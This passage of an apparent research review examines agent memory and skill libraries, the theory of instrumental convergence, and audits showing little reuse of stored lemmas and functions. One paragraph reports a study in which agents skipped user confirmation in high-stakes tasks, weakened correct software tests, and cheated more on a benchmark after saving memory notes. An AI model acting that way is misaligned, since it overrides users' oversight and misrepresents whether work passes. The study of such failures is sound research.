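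The experiment is less convincing about transfer to new tasks. JARVIS-1 practised on the whole task pool, so its memory probably held plans for many of the test items. If the pool was the same 200-odd tasks as the test, 425 successes would average about two per task. Making the same item again in a new world is useful, but it's a weaker form of reuse than making new items, as Voyager had to do in its new-world test.

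Memory also didn't make up for a language model's lack of knowledge about Minecraft. With the same practice, JARVIS-1 performed about as well using ChatGPT as using GPT-4, but much worse using LLaMA2 70B, an open model that knew little about the game. A smaller LLaMA2 model with extra training on Minecraft text came close to ChatGPT. An agent with a weak planner makes less use of old plans and also has fewer successes to store.

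The memory experiment would be hard to repeat from the public code. The release, CraftJarvis' *JARVIS-1* (2023), included a partial memory without the stored situations and left out the code for visual retrieval and for learning with a growing memory.

### Stored plans and stored code

JARVIS-1's planner writes each step of a plan as a function call inside a Python function, but the scaffold never runs that function. It uses another prompt to extract a goal from each line, then passes the goal to the controller or the game.

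A plan therefore transfers the order of the steps, the materials and the quantities, but not the knowledge of how to chop down a tree, which is in the controller's weights. Voyager's programs contain more of the procedure, such as what to do if there are no logs in the inventory, although they too rely on ready-made functions for basic actions.

Programs are also easier to combine than plans, because one program can call another. JARVIS-1 can retrieve separate plans for a book, diamonds and obsidian, but the planner has to fit them together. If the combined plan works, the agent stores it as a new record, with all the steps written out again.

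An old plan also mixes recipes that work in every Minecraft world with details of one place. *Optimus-1*, a Minecraft agent from 2024, stores the two separately, with knowledge of the game in a graph and summaries of past experience in a pool.

Programs and plans tend to fail in different ways. A faulty program repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions arise, but it often produces an error message that helps the model repair it. A planner can adapt an old plan, for example by leaving out the crafting table if the agent already has one, but it may also copy a step that no longer works.

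Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can do in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*. Their agents used Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion weights and attempted 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent types commands to find, clean or heat objects. The scaffold retrieved ten records of past successes for each task, and the researchers varied the form of the records but not which ones were retrieved.

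| What the agent received | Success, 14B | Success, 72B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved records | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full records | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Full records, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full records, with outdated commands corrected | 82.1% | 88.1% |

The records came from an older version of the task that used different wording for some commands. Correcting 19 of the 877 lines turned a very harmful memory into one that seemed to help. Length was a minor problem for the smaller model, but shortening the records recovered more than half of the larger model's loss. The harm is much better established than the benefit, because shortened and corrected records raised the smaller model's success by only 9 percentage points over no records, which was not statistically significant.

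All these records described real successes, so a rule that admits only successes would have admitted them all. An outdated command would also break a stored program, but if all the programs send their commands through one shared function, correcting that function would fix them all.

### How agents copy their own past

Agents also copy records that were wrong from the start. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three GPT-4o-mini agents. One answers questions about hospital records by writing code, one plans a car's path, and one detects attacks on internet-connected devices. Each agent retrieves past tasks and its outputs for them. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved task, the more closely the agent's new output resembled the retrieved output.

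The researchers call this experience-following. A larger store is more likely to contain a close match, so the agent copies more as its memory grows. Whether this helps depends on what the store contains:

| Which new records the agent kept | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
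| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All four versions started with the same 100 or 180 examples. Keeping everything gave the hospital agent over 2,400 records but made it almost a quarter less accurate than with only the original 100. With the strictest rule, it kept about 1,000 records and more than doubled its accuracy.

To test whether errors in the records caused the failures, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved records with correct paths in place of its old outputs. Performance improved from the start. When the agent stored every record, the gap between the corrected and original versions widened over time, as one would expect if the agent copies a mistake, stores the result and later copies that. Under the strictest rule for what to store, the gap gradually closed.

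The hospital agent stores code, so this problem can arise with code as well as plans, whenever a model reads an old solution as an example. The strictest rule also relied on correct answers that an agent in normal use wouldn't have. In Minecraft, an agent can check its inventory to see whether a plan worked, which is nearly as good as having the correct answer and may be one reason JARVIS-1's memory helped.

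An agent could instead extract general lessons from its records, but these can also be wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared these options on household, shopping and science tasks, using three open models. After ten rounds of practice, agents that stored episodes succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored lessons, 49.3% for agents that stored both, and 40.6% for a basic agent without memory. The best method kept the episodes, wrote new guidance from them when a task called for it, and then discarded the guidance. It succeeded on 59.9% of tasks.

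Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suggest that an agent can keep relearning a wrong lesson. It follows the lesson, stores the resulting episode in memory, and then draws the same lesson from that episode. Their evidence is only a correlation. In most settings, lessons that descended from suspect ones were more often suspect themselves, but difficult tasks could have made both suspect.

Old episodes can also help an agent check its lessons. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, linked each lesson to the episode it came from, so the agent could look up what had happened. Average scores across eight sets of tasks rose from 79.5 without memory to 87.0 with lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. They also reran the agent without memory and found that it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved in most attempts, so some failures that seem to be caused by memory are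 due to chance. But for tasks the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory and then failed with it, a language-model judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed.

More capable models still benefit from stored experience. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated retail customer-service tasks from 58.3% to 76.1% without changing its weights. However, their system stores skills and rules for tracking progress rather than episodes, and the comparison adds them all at once, so it does not separate their effects.

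More capable models can also learn the wrong thing from harmless experience. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models and found that agents whose users had asked them to skip confirmation on minor coding chores later skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. Memory notes saved after legitimately fixing outdated software tests also led agents to weaken correct tests. On a cheating benchmark, such notes increased cheating more in the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models.

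## What does the theory of instrumental goals predict about collecting skills?

In Voyager and JARVIS-1, the scaffold controls when to save. The theory of instrumental goals concerns agents that make such choices themselves. An instrumental goal is one an agent seeks because it helps to achieve something else, as a commuter might want a car to get to work. A final goal is one it seeks for its own sake. If knowledge and skill help with nearly every final goal, agents with very different final goals might all collect skills.

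The same theory also implies that agents have reasons to stop collecting skills, because writing, storing and searching them takes resources. To compare the theory with real agents, we need to know how much collecting it predicts and under what conditions.

### Why most goals give a reason to improve

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the argument in two early talks. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, describes an AI as a system that has goals and acts to make them more likely to come about. Such a system can improve itself, which makes all its later actions more effective. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk on the paper *The Basic AI Drives*, adds that a system with better algorithms, or a faster rate of learning, will perform better "forever". This applies to almost any goal, so a chess program and a program that designs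 medicines would both gain from learning faster.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include cognitive enhancement, self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better technology and more resources. Better reasoning improves an agent's decisions, which makes it more likely to achieve its final goals, whatever they are. Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons.

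A stored program or lesson improves what an agent knows or can do, so it counts as a modest cognitive enhancement. A stored program could also count as technology, since Bostrom lists more efficient algorithms under that heading. The argument is the same in both cases.

### Reasons to stop collecting

Neither author concluded that agents should improve themselves no matter what resources it takes. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro considers a program that can store answers instead of recomputing them. More storage makes it faster, up to the extreme of a table that holds every answer, but each addition usually helps less than the one before. A rational system with limited space would therefore divide it among its uses so that a little more space would bring the same benefit in each. Omohundro calls this the Resource Balance Principle and also applies it to learning time and to which mathematical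 theorems are worth storing. In the later talk, Omohundro expects a system to remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

Bostrom sees no general reason for agents to seek enhancements that don't help with their goals. Fixing inconsistent beliefs, for example, doesn't always help. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. A clever bookmaker could sell it two tickets at 60p each, one that pays £1 if it rains and one that pays £1 if it doesn't. The agent would pay £1.20 and get back £1. But an agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by keeping its inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

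An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little need for knowledge of its own. Similarly, a language model that learnt the relevant facts in training may have little need to collect more. And if knowledge takes time to acquire, or requires more storage and processing, an agent may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

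Bostrom expects a rational agent to value enhancement very highly in one situation, when its goals are nearly unlimited and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. An agent fixing a bug or looking for diamonds in Minecraft is far from that situation. Its task has an end, and a skill that becomes useful only afterward doesn't help with the task.

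### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard way to put a number on the worth of a piece of knowledge. Bostrom gives it in a footnote: take the expected result of the best decision with the information, and subtract the expected result of the best decision without it. In symbols,

V(I) = E[max over a of E(U | a, I)] − max over a of E(U | a)

where a is an action, U measures how well things turn out, and I is what the agent will learn. The outer average is over the different things it might learn.

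Suppose a Minecraft agent has time to search one of two caves for iron. The iron has a 60% chance of being in the left cave and a 40% chance of being in the right one. Without more information, the agent should go left, and it succeeds 60% of the time. A reliable map would raise this to 100%, so the map's value is the extra 40 percentage points.

Now the agent gets a vague clue instead of the map. The clue has a 20% chance of raising the probability of the left cave to 80% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 55%. The agent goes left in both cases, so its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.6, the same as before. The clue makes the agent's beliefs more accurate, but it is worth nothing because it never changes the decision.

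In this model, information can never have negative value, since the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom warns that the model leaves out some real complications, such as agents that value knowledge for its own sake or that can see into one another's minds. The model also assumes that agents always make the best decision with what they know, which is at least as doubtful for language-model agents. The ALFWorld agents, for example, did worse with outdated commands in their prompts, which a perfect decision-maker would have ignored.

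### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take time that Gallow values more, and would probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the same distinction. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too.

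Gallow imagines an artificial agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Time Sia spends improving its own mind delays the milk. One such example doesn't refute a thesis about most goals, so Gallow asks what Sia would probably do if we knew nothing about its goals. We assign each way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia likes it. The numbers are drawn independently and have the same average, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.

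Gallow proves that under these assumptions, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. For every set of desires that makes enhancement better than some alternative, there is another, equally probable set that makes the alternative better. The second set reverses the first, so that whatever Sia liked more than average it now likes less than average by the same amount.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best option. If the values Sia assigns to outcomes are normally distributed, Sia is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. The value of an act that is certain to lead to one outcome varies as much as the value of that outcome. An act that leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability averages their values, so its value varies only 71% as much, and it is less likely to be either the best or the worst option.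 Gallow thinks enhancement, if anything, makes results less predictable, because Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. Sia is also more likely to choose acts that leave more choices for later. Overall, Gallow concludes that we should not give better than even odds to Sia choosing enhancement.

In the online discussion of *Instrumental Convergence?*, the draft that contains this argument, a reader objected that none of Gallow's models include actions that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which the reader took to be the point of instrumental convergence. The reader proposed a scenario with a million steps, where most actions change the world slightly and a few make all later actions more powerful. Gallow answered that the proof covers every possible decision, including a choice between complete plans. More plans might begin with one of these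 empowering actions, which would favour taking it, but the results of those plans would be harder to predict, which would count against it. Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger.

The reader then argued that comparing complete plans two at a time is the wrong test. Suppose an agent has ten plans, each certain to lead to a different outcome, and nine of them begin with learning a skill. If we draw how much the agent likes each outcome from the same distribution, either plan in any pair is equally likely to be the better one, as Gallow proved. But each plan is also equally likely to be the best of the ten, so there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with learning the skill.

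Gallow already accepts this effect as the tendency towards more choices. It applies to skills that open up new options, but many skills only make existing options quicker or more reliable. The reader's final scenario covers these skills, because an improvement there makes each action ten times as powerful without changing the number of actions.

Whether improvement helps there depends on Gallow's assumption that Sia's liking for each outcome is unrelated to its liking for the others. If so, more powerful actions just lead to different outcomes that are no more likely to be good. Another commenter on Gallow's draft doubted the assumption, because outcomes share features and an agent would probably like similar outcomes to a similar degree. In that case, power helps a great deal. Suppose a number starts at 0, and an agent has ten moves to bring it as close as possible to a target between −1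 and 1. Each move shifts the number by up to 0.01, so the agent can reach any target within 0.1 of the start. If it spends the first move on practice that makes the other nine moves ten times as large, it can reach any target within 0.9. When targets are spread evenly, practice brings the number closer to the target 90% of the time and never leaves it further away.

Most tasks that people give to agents have this kind of structure. Someone who wants a program to pass 100 tests usually prefers 99 passes to 50. So the reply seems right that Gallow's proof doesn't settle the matter for realistic goals. But if practice took nine of the ten moves, the one remaining move would cover a distance of 0.1, and the agent would have gained nothing. In the reader's scenario, an improvement takes one step out of a million, while Sia's trip to the shop is very short. Much of the disagreement is therefore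 about how many steps an improvement takes and how much work remains.

How much a skill helps also depends on the agent's tasks. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek power, but doubts that it predicts much, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Similarly, a program for smelting iron and a program for fighting zombies both enhance an agent's abilities, but we can't say which adds more until we know what tasks are coming.

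### A rule for saving skills

Suppose an agent has just solved a task and could save its solution as a skill. Let n be the number of later tasks, p the chance that it will use the skill in any one of them, and s the number of steps the skill saves each time. The expected saving is then ps steps per task.

The skill also makes every task slightly more expensive, including tasks in which the agent doesn't use it, because the agent or its retrieval step has to consider one more entry. Call this search burden d. Writing and checking the skill costs c steps, once. Adding everything up gives

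net value = n(ps − d) − c

Suppose a skill takes 3 steps to write, saves 5 steps per use, and adds 0.05 steps of searching to each of 50 later tasks. If the chance of using it on each task is 4%, it saves an average of 0.2 steps per task, or 0.15 after subtracting the searching. Over 50 tasks that comes to 7.5 steps, or 4.5 after subtracting the 3 spent writing the skill. If the chance of use is only 1%, the average saving is 0.05 steps per task, which the searching cancels exactly, so the net loss stays at 3 steps however many tasks follow.

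With 50 tasks to come, the skill breaks even if its chance of use is 2.2%. If the chance is 4%, it needs 20 tasks to break even.

The idea is much older than language-model agents. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) stated a similar condition for PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that learnt rules to guide its own search. The total benefit of applying a rule had to outweigh the total effort of testing whether it applied. Yang and colleagues similarly ask whether the savings from reusing skills in current libraries justify the effort of building, accessing and managing them.

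The search burden can include more than reading time. In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), skills that ranked high in retrieval often added overhead without changing whether the agent got the right answer, and redundant or mismatched material occasionally caused errors. As for n, Zhang notes that a comparison between mature libraries need not show how much work it takes to set up a new one for a short workload. Setting up a library could easily take more effort than it saves in an afternoon, even if it would save effort over a year.

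The formula counts only steps, so valuing a skill that turns failures into successes requires deciding how many steps a success is worth. It also holds d fixed, although a larger library may be harder to search. The saving s must be measured against what the agent would otherwise have done, so a second copy of a skill saves nothing and has a net value of −nd − c.

Deciding whether to keep a skill is also different from deciding whether to write it, because the agent has already spent c. With a 3% chance of use and 20 tasks left, the skill from the example will save another 2 steps after subtracting its search burden. That is enough to justify keeping the skill, but not enough to justify writing it, which takes 3 steps. An agent that never deletes old files may simply be ignoring the steps it spent writing them, which it can't recover.

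### Unused skills and excess

An agent can have a library full of unused skills without having collected too many. Suppose each skill takes 3 steps to write, adds a negligible search burden and has a 10% chance of saving 100 steps at some point. Its expected net value is 0.1 × 100 − 3 = 7 steps, so the agent should store it, even though nine in ten such skills will go unused. Writing a hundred of them would take 300 steps, and on average ten would be useful and save 1,000 steps in total.

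A small library can look entirely useless even if every skill in it was worth saving. If an agent saves ten of these skills, each with an independent 10% chance of being used, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that it will never use any of them.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a skill helps because agents use it often. If a skill takes 3 steps to write and saves 0.2 steps in each of ten tasks, agents use it every time, but its net value is −1 step. Li therefore asks researchers to report how often agents use skills separately from how much the skills help.

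A better definition is that an agent collects to excess if it saves entries whose expected net value was negative, given what it could have known at the time. By this definition, an agent with good reason to expect 50 smelting tasks doesn't collect to excess by saving a smelting program, even if it then gets none of those tasks. Filling its store with copies of that program would be excessive, even if later tasks happened to call all of them.

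To measure excess, researchers need estimates of p and s that don't depend on the outcome of the run being judged. They could run the agent on many task sequences of the same kind, record how often each type of skill is useful, and use those rates to judge the skills it stores in a new run. This takes far more work than counting unused files.

Even then, we can't infer a motive from the excess, because an agent might save too much if it overestimates how often tasks repeat or ignores that each new file makes searching harder.

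### Four sources of accumulation

A library can grow for at least four reasons:

- **A scaffold rule.** The program around the model saves entries automatically, as Voyager's does with every program its critic approves.
- **A prompted goal.** Someone has told the agent to save lessons or to become as skilled as possible, and it is following the instruction.
- **A choice made for later use.** The agent is free to save or not, and it saves what it expects to need. This is the behaviour that Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments predict.
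- **A final goal of collecting.** The agent wants to have skills even if they will never help it with anything else.

Several of these can operate at once. For example, a prompt might ask an agent to keep useful notes but let it decide which notes are useful. Researchers can rule out a scaffold rule by making saving an optional action, and a prompted goal by removing every instruction that favours saving or self-improvement. It is harder to distinguish an agent that saves skills for later use from one that values collecting for its own sake, because both may build exactly the same library.

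At least one much simpler system has developed something like a final goal of collecting. Thorstad discusses an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and in places with plenty of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had presumably been useful throughout its training, so training didn't separate the means from the end. A language model that developers reward for keeping good notes could in principle come to collect notes for their own sake.

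Thorstad thinks this is unlikely for models trained on text that covers most of human knowledge, since they can easily explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When Thorstad put the strategy to OpenAI's GPT-4o, it rejected the idea because the game gives points for opening chests. The answer shows that the model understands the problem when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about how a model behaves as an agent, hundreds of steps into a task, when it has a save command and no one has raised the problem.

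### A test with no later tasks

To separate saving for later use from collecting for its own sake, tell the agent credibly that no later task will come, make saving costly, and see whether it still saves. With n = 0, the saving rule gives a net value of −c. An agent that saves only for later use should therefore stop, while an agent that values having the skill might carry on. If it places a value f on simply having the skill, the rule becomes

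net value = n(ps − d) − c + f

and with no later tasks it should save whenever f is greater than c.

The test must penalize saving, because otherwise an agent loses nothing by saving a useless skill. The researchers could deduct points from the agent's score on the current task for each entry it saves. Bostrom makes a related point that even a modest final goal can lead to unlimited accumulation. If extra resources had no downside, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring them forever to recount the paperclips. Trying several penalties would also show roughly how much the agent values saving. If it stops saving at a penalty of 3 points, f could still be 1 or 2.

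The announcement has to be credible because even slight doubt can justify saving many skills. The skill in the earlier example takes 3 steps to save and has a 10% chance of sparing the agent 100 steps. The agent should still save it if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the announcement is false and work will continue as usual. If the skill might spare it 1,000 steps, that threshold falls to 3%. The researchers could show the agent a record of earlier rounds in which the same announcement was always true, and tell it that they will erase the store at the end. Erasing the store also removes another reason to save skills, which is to help whoever inherits the files.

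A graded version of the test relies less on the agent believing that there will be no more work at all. The researchers announce different numbers of later tasks and watch how saving changes. With the earlier values for s, d and c, the net value of saving a skill is:

| Later tasks | 10% chance of use | 4% chance of use | 1% chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +19.5 | +4.5 | −3 |
| 20 | +6 | 0 | −3 |
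| 10 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

As fewer tasks remain, an agent that saves skills for later use should stop saving rarely needed skills first, then common ones. An agent with a strong final goal of collecting skills would keep saving both kinds. Experiments that let agents choose what to save already provide part of the set-up for testing this.

If an agent fails the test and keeps saving at n = 0, the researchers still have to rule out habit. Its training may have included many examples of good agents writing notes at the end of a job, and it may write them without considering whether to. The researchers could remind the agent, just before it saves, that the entry will lose it points and that nobody will ever read it, which ought to weaken a habit. They could also disable the save command and see whether the agent looks for a different place to put its skills, which would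 be much harder to explain as habit.

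## How often did early systems reuse what they had stored?

Whether a skill is worth saving depends largely on how often later tasks will use it. The Voyager paper doesn't report this, but other researchers counted reuse in two mathematical systems from the same period, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, and found almost none. Both systems were designed to build reusable libraries, and both beat systems without one.

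### LEGO-Prover's lemmas

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that stores lemmas, smaller results that help prove larger ones, for use in later proofs. The system stores a lemma only if Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts it. This rule is much stricter than Voyager's.

LEGO-Prover tries to turn a proof in ordinary English into one that Isabelle accepts. The problems come from miniF2F, a set of 488 school competition problems, half for validation and half for testing. The system makes up to 100 attempts at each problem. In each attempt, a component called the prover breaks the English proof into steps and lists lemmas that might help. The scaffold retrieves four to six stored lemmas, and the prover writes a formal proof with these in its prompt. Lemmas in the new proof that Isabelle accepts enter the library. The statements of those that fail go on a list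 of requests, together with the lemmas the prover listed earlier.

Meanwhile, a second component, the evolver, tries to prove the requested lemmas. It also rewrites stored ones to make them more widely useful, for example by replacing specific numbers with variables. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, almost 90% of them from the evolver. As in Voyager, the scaffold saves lemmas automatically.

Given human-written English proofs, LEGO-Prover solved 50.0% of the test problems, while the best earlier system solved 45.5%. In a separate experiment with 50 attempts per problem, it solved 50.4% of the validation problems with the library and evolver and 47.1% without them.

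### TroVE's functions

*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) applied a similar idea to Python functions. Its benchmarks included 3,201 competition-style questions in seven areas from MATH. TroVE processes each question once and writes 15 programs to answer it. Five don't use the library, five have to create a new helper function, and five have to import something from the library.

TroVE has no proof checker and no access to the correct answers. It runs all 15 programs, discards those that crash and picks the most common answer. It then selects the simplest program that gives that answer and adds any new functions in it to the library. TroVE periodically deletes functions with fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) uses, where n is the number of questions so far. After 200 questions the threshold is 1.15, so a function needs at least two uses to stay in the library.

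With CodeLlama, a small open model, TroVE was more accurate in all seven areas than a baseline that wrote programs without a library. In intermediate algebra, for example, accuracy rose from 5% to 11%.

### The 2024 audit

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether the stored entries caused these gains. For LEGO-Prover, they used the logs released by its developers, which cover only the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. They looked for lemmas that appeared in the prover's prompt and then in its solution. A lemma counts as reused once if it appears in two solutions, twice if it appears in three, and so on.

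| Problems and source of the English proofs | Solved | Lemmas in prompts | Lemmas copied into two solutions | Lemma names in two solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, GPT-4 | 127 | 374 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation, human | 135 | 265 | 0 | 1 |
| Test, GPT-4 | 111 | 255 | 0 | 2 |
| Test, human | 122 | 339 | 1 | 2 |

Of the more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 (about 6%) were included in the prover's prompts in these logs. One of them appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

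The 6% figure is low partly because the logs cover only 495 successful attempts, each with at most six retrieved lemmas for a validation problem or four for a test problem. Even if no lemma had appeared twice, these attempts could have included only about 2,500 lemmas, or 11% of the library. Other lemmas may have appeared in the prompts of failed attempts, which the logs leave out. The near absence of repeated use is stronger evidence of limited reuse, because it concerns lemmas that did appear in the prover's prompts.

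Counting only exact copies of a lemma could miss some reuse, since the model might add a comment or change a space. The researchers therefore also counted cases in which only the lemma's name reappeared. This can overcount reuse. In one example, the prompt contains a lemma about (a + b)², and the model gives the same name to its own lemma about (a − b)(a + c). Even by this looser count, only six lemmas were reused, each once.

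These results seem to conflict with the original paper. *LEGO-Prover* reports that retrieved lemmas helped with 24% of the 135 validation problems solved with human-written proofs, or about 32 problems, and that about half of those solutions contained a retrieved lemma directly. But these figures count every use of a lemma, including its first. Most of the directly used lemmas came from the evolver's work on requests, so the system may well have written many of them for the same problem they later helped solve.

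An example in the audit looks like a case of this. The problem is to find the smallest possible value of (xy − 1)² + (x + y)². The third step of its English proof concludes that x² + y² + x²y² + 1 is at least 1. The prompt for the successful attempt contains a lemma called "step3" that proves this same inequality, and the prover copies it. The lemma probably came from an earlier attempt at the same problem.

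The audit could have missed some transfer between problems because of how it counted reuse. If LEGO-Prover wrote a lemma while working on one problem and used it only in the solution to another, the audit would count one use and no reuse.

TroVE's developers had not released logs, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran the system and got accuracies within two percentage points of the published ones. The final libraries held 15 functions, all in three of the seven areas. Only two functions contributed to later correct answers, and both are simple enough that a model that can write Python hardly needs a library for them. The one that tests for perfect squares helped once and the one that tests for primes helped twice, for a total of three successful reuses in 3,201 questions.

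TroVE also stores import statements, such as a line that loads a mathematics package, but this count leaves them out. A model could easily write such a line without retrieving it, so its appearance in a program isn't evidence of reuse.

### Other explanations for the gains

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues favour self-correction over library reuse as the explanation for LEGO-Prover's higher scores. When the prover fails to prove a lemma, the lemma goes on the request list, the evolver tries again, and a successful proof can be used in the next attempt at the same problem. Asking the prover for useful lemmas may also help it to plan. Neither mechanism requires carrying anything over from one problem to another.

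They tested this by giving each problem its own library and request list, which left self-correction in place but stopped problems from sharing lemmas. They ran both versions twice with GPT-4o-mini, making 50 attempts at each of 12 random validation problems. Each time, the version without sharing solved one fewer problem. In the solutions found only by the version with sharing, the retrieved lemmas that might have helped were all very basic, such as the fact that a² is never negative.

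This experiment is too small to settle much. One problem out of 12 is about 8 percentage points, more than twice the 3.3-point gain reported in the original paper, so the result is compatible with a library that helps as much as that paper claimed, or more. With only 12 problems, a shared library also has less to learn from, which puts it at a disadvantage. The main evidence against LEGO-Prover's library is therefore the reuse counts.

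Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point to majority voting as an explanation for TroVE's results. If four of the 15 programs print 12 and the other eleven each print a different number, the vote picks 12, which may well be right even though most of the programs were wrong. Voting works without a library, as long as correct programs agree with one another more often than incorrect ones do.

To test this, they replaced the five programs that import from the library with three more that ignore it and two more that create a function. The total remained 15, and so did the vote. They compared the two versions in four of the seven areas:

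| Area | TroVE, re-run | TroVE without library imports |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 24% | 25% |
| Number theory | 27% | 31% |
| Intermediate algebra | 13% | 15% |
| Geometry | 6% | 5% |

Each figure is the best of five runs. The version without imports also did better on average across the runs in every area except geometry, and two of the three improvements were statistically significant. The geometry library contained only import statements, so learnt functions can't explain TroVE's small advantage there. Removing the library probably helped because a third of the attempts no longer had to use functions that rarely fitted the question.

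This experiment is much better than the one on LEGO-Prover because it covers about 1,500 questions, repeats each run five times and keeps the number of attempts the same. It doesn't show that voting alone produced the original gain, because writing a helper function could also help a model think through a problem, even if it never reuses the function. Suppa and Kopčan, in *Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools*, tested more directly whether keeping tools helps, using programming and airline customer-service tasks. Agents that discarded each tool after use did about as well as agents that kept their tools, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points across ten comparisons.

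### Soft use in the 2025 follow-up

A stored lemma can help even if a model borrows only its structure, as a programmer might start from old code and change half the lines. *LEGO-Prover* had suggested that many lemmas help in this way, but the 2024 audit did not measure this kind of reuse.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, ran LEGO-Prover again with three newer models and developed such a measure. They first checked how often a solution contained a lemma from its prompt:

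| Model and share of the test set | Successful attempts | Contained an exact copy | Contained a lemma's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | 43 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 100% | 189 | 13 | 47 |

The models could therefore use retrieved lemmas, and sometimes did. But no lemma appeared word for word in two solutions from any model. One lemma's name did appear in two solutions, but only in a faulty step that the system's automatic repairs then replaced.

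The audit's strict definition of reuse could not have hidden much direct reuse. Only 19 of the 273 solutions contained an exact copy of a retrieved lemma. Even if all of those lemmas had come from work on other problems, only 7% of solutions would have involved direct reuse.

To measure soft use, the researchers split each lemma into pieces at the spaces and compared it with the solution. They counted how many pieces they would have to delete or replace for the rest to appear in the solution in the same order. Extra text in the solution didn't count against the match, because a proof normally contains more than one lemma. As a similarity score, this is

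similarity = 1 − d/N

where N is the number of pieces in the lemma and d the number to delete or replace. An exact copy scores 1. If a lemma has ten pieces and seven of them appear in order, it scores 0.7.

Long proofs in the same formal language share many words by chance, so a similarity score means little without a comparison. The researchers compared the retrieved lemmas with lemmas from the same library that the prover hadn't seen, and with unrelated lemmas written by humans. More of the retrieved lemmas than of the unseen ones closely matched at least one solution, which is good evidence of soft use.

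They then asked how many lemmas matched at least two solutions. By this measure, the retrieved lemmas did no better than the unseen ones. At a similarity of about 0.7, the share of solutions with a lemma that also matched another solution was close to zero. At the similarity where that share reached zero, 30 to 40% of solutions still matched at least one of their own retrieved lemmas. Each of LEGO-Prover's lemmas seems to have been useful mostly for a single problem.

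The measure can miss some forms of reuse. Suppose a lemma contains the line "a^2 + b^2 >= 2 * a * b" and a solution states the same fact as "x^2 + y^2 >= 2 * x * y". Only five of the nine pieces match, so the line scores 0.56 although the mathematics is identical. The researchers acknowledge that their measure could miss heavy paraphrasing or imitation of a lemma's general structure. They argue that such reuse would be less valuable because a model has more chances to make a mistake the further it departs from a checked proof. That argument is reasonable, but it applies less to renaming variables, which carries little risk of error.

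Retrieval may also have prevented reuse. A prover can't reuse a lemma that appears in only one prompt, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues note that some problems shared no retrieved lemmas with any other problem. With GPT-4o-mini, 583 different lemmas appeared in the prompts of 189 successful attempts. If each prompt had room for four lemmas, as in the original test runs, at least 70% of those lemmas appeared in only one of these prompts.

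### Higher accuracy without reuse

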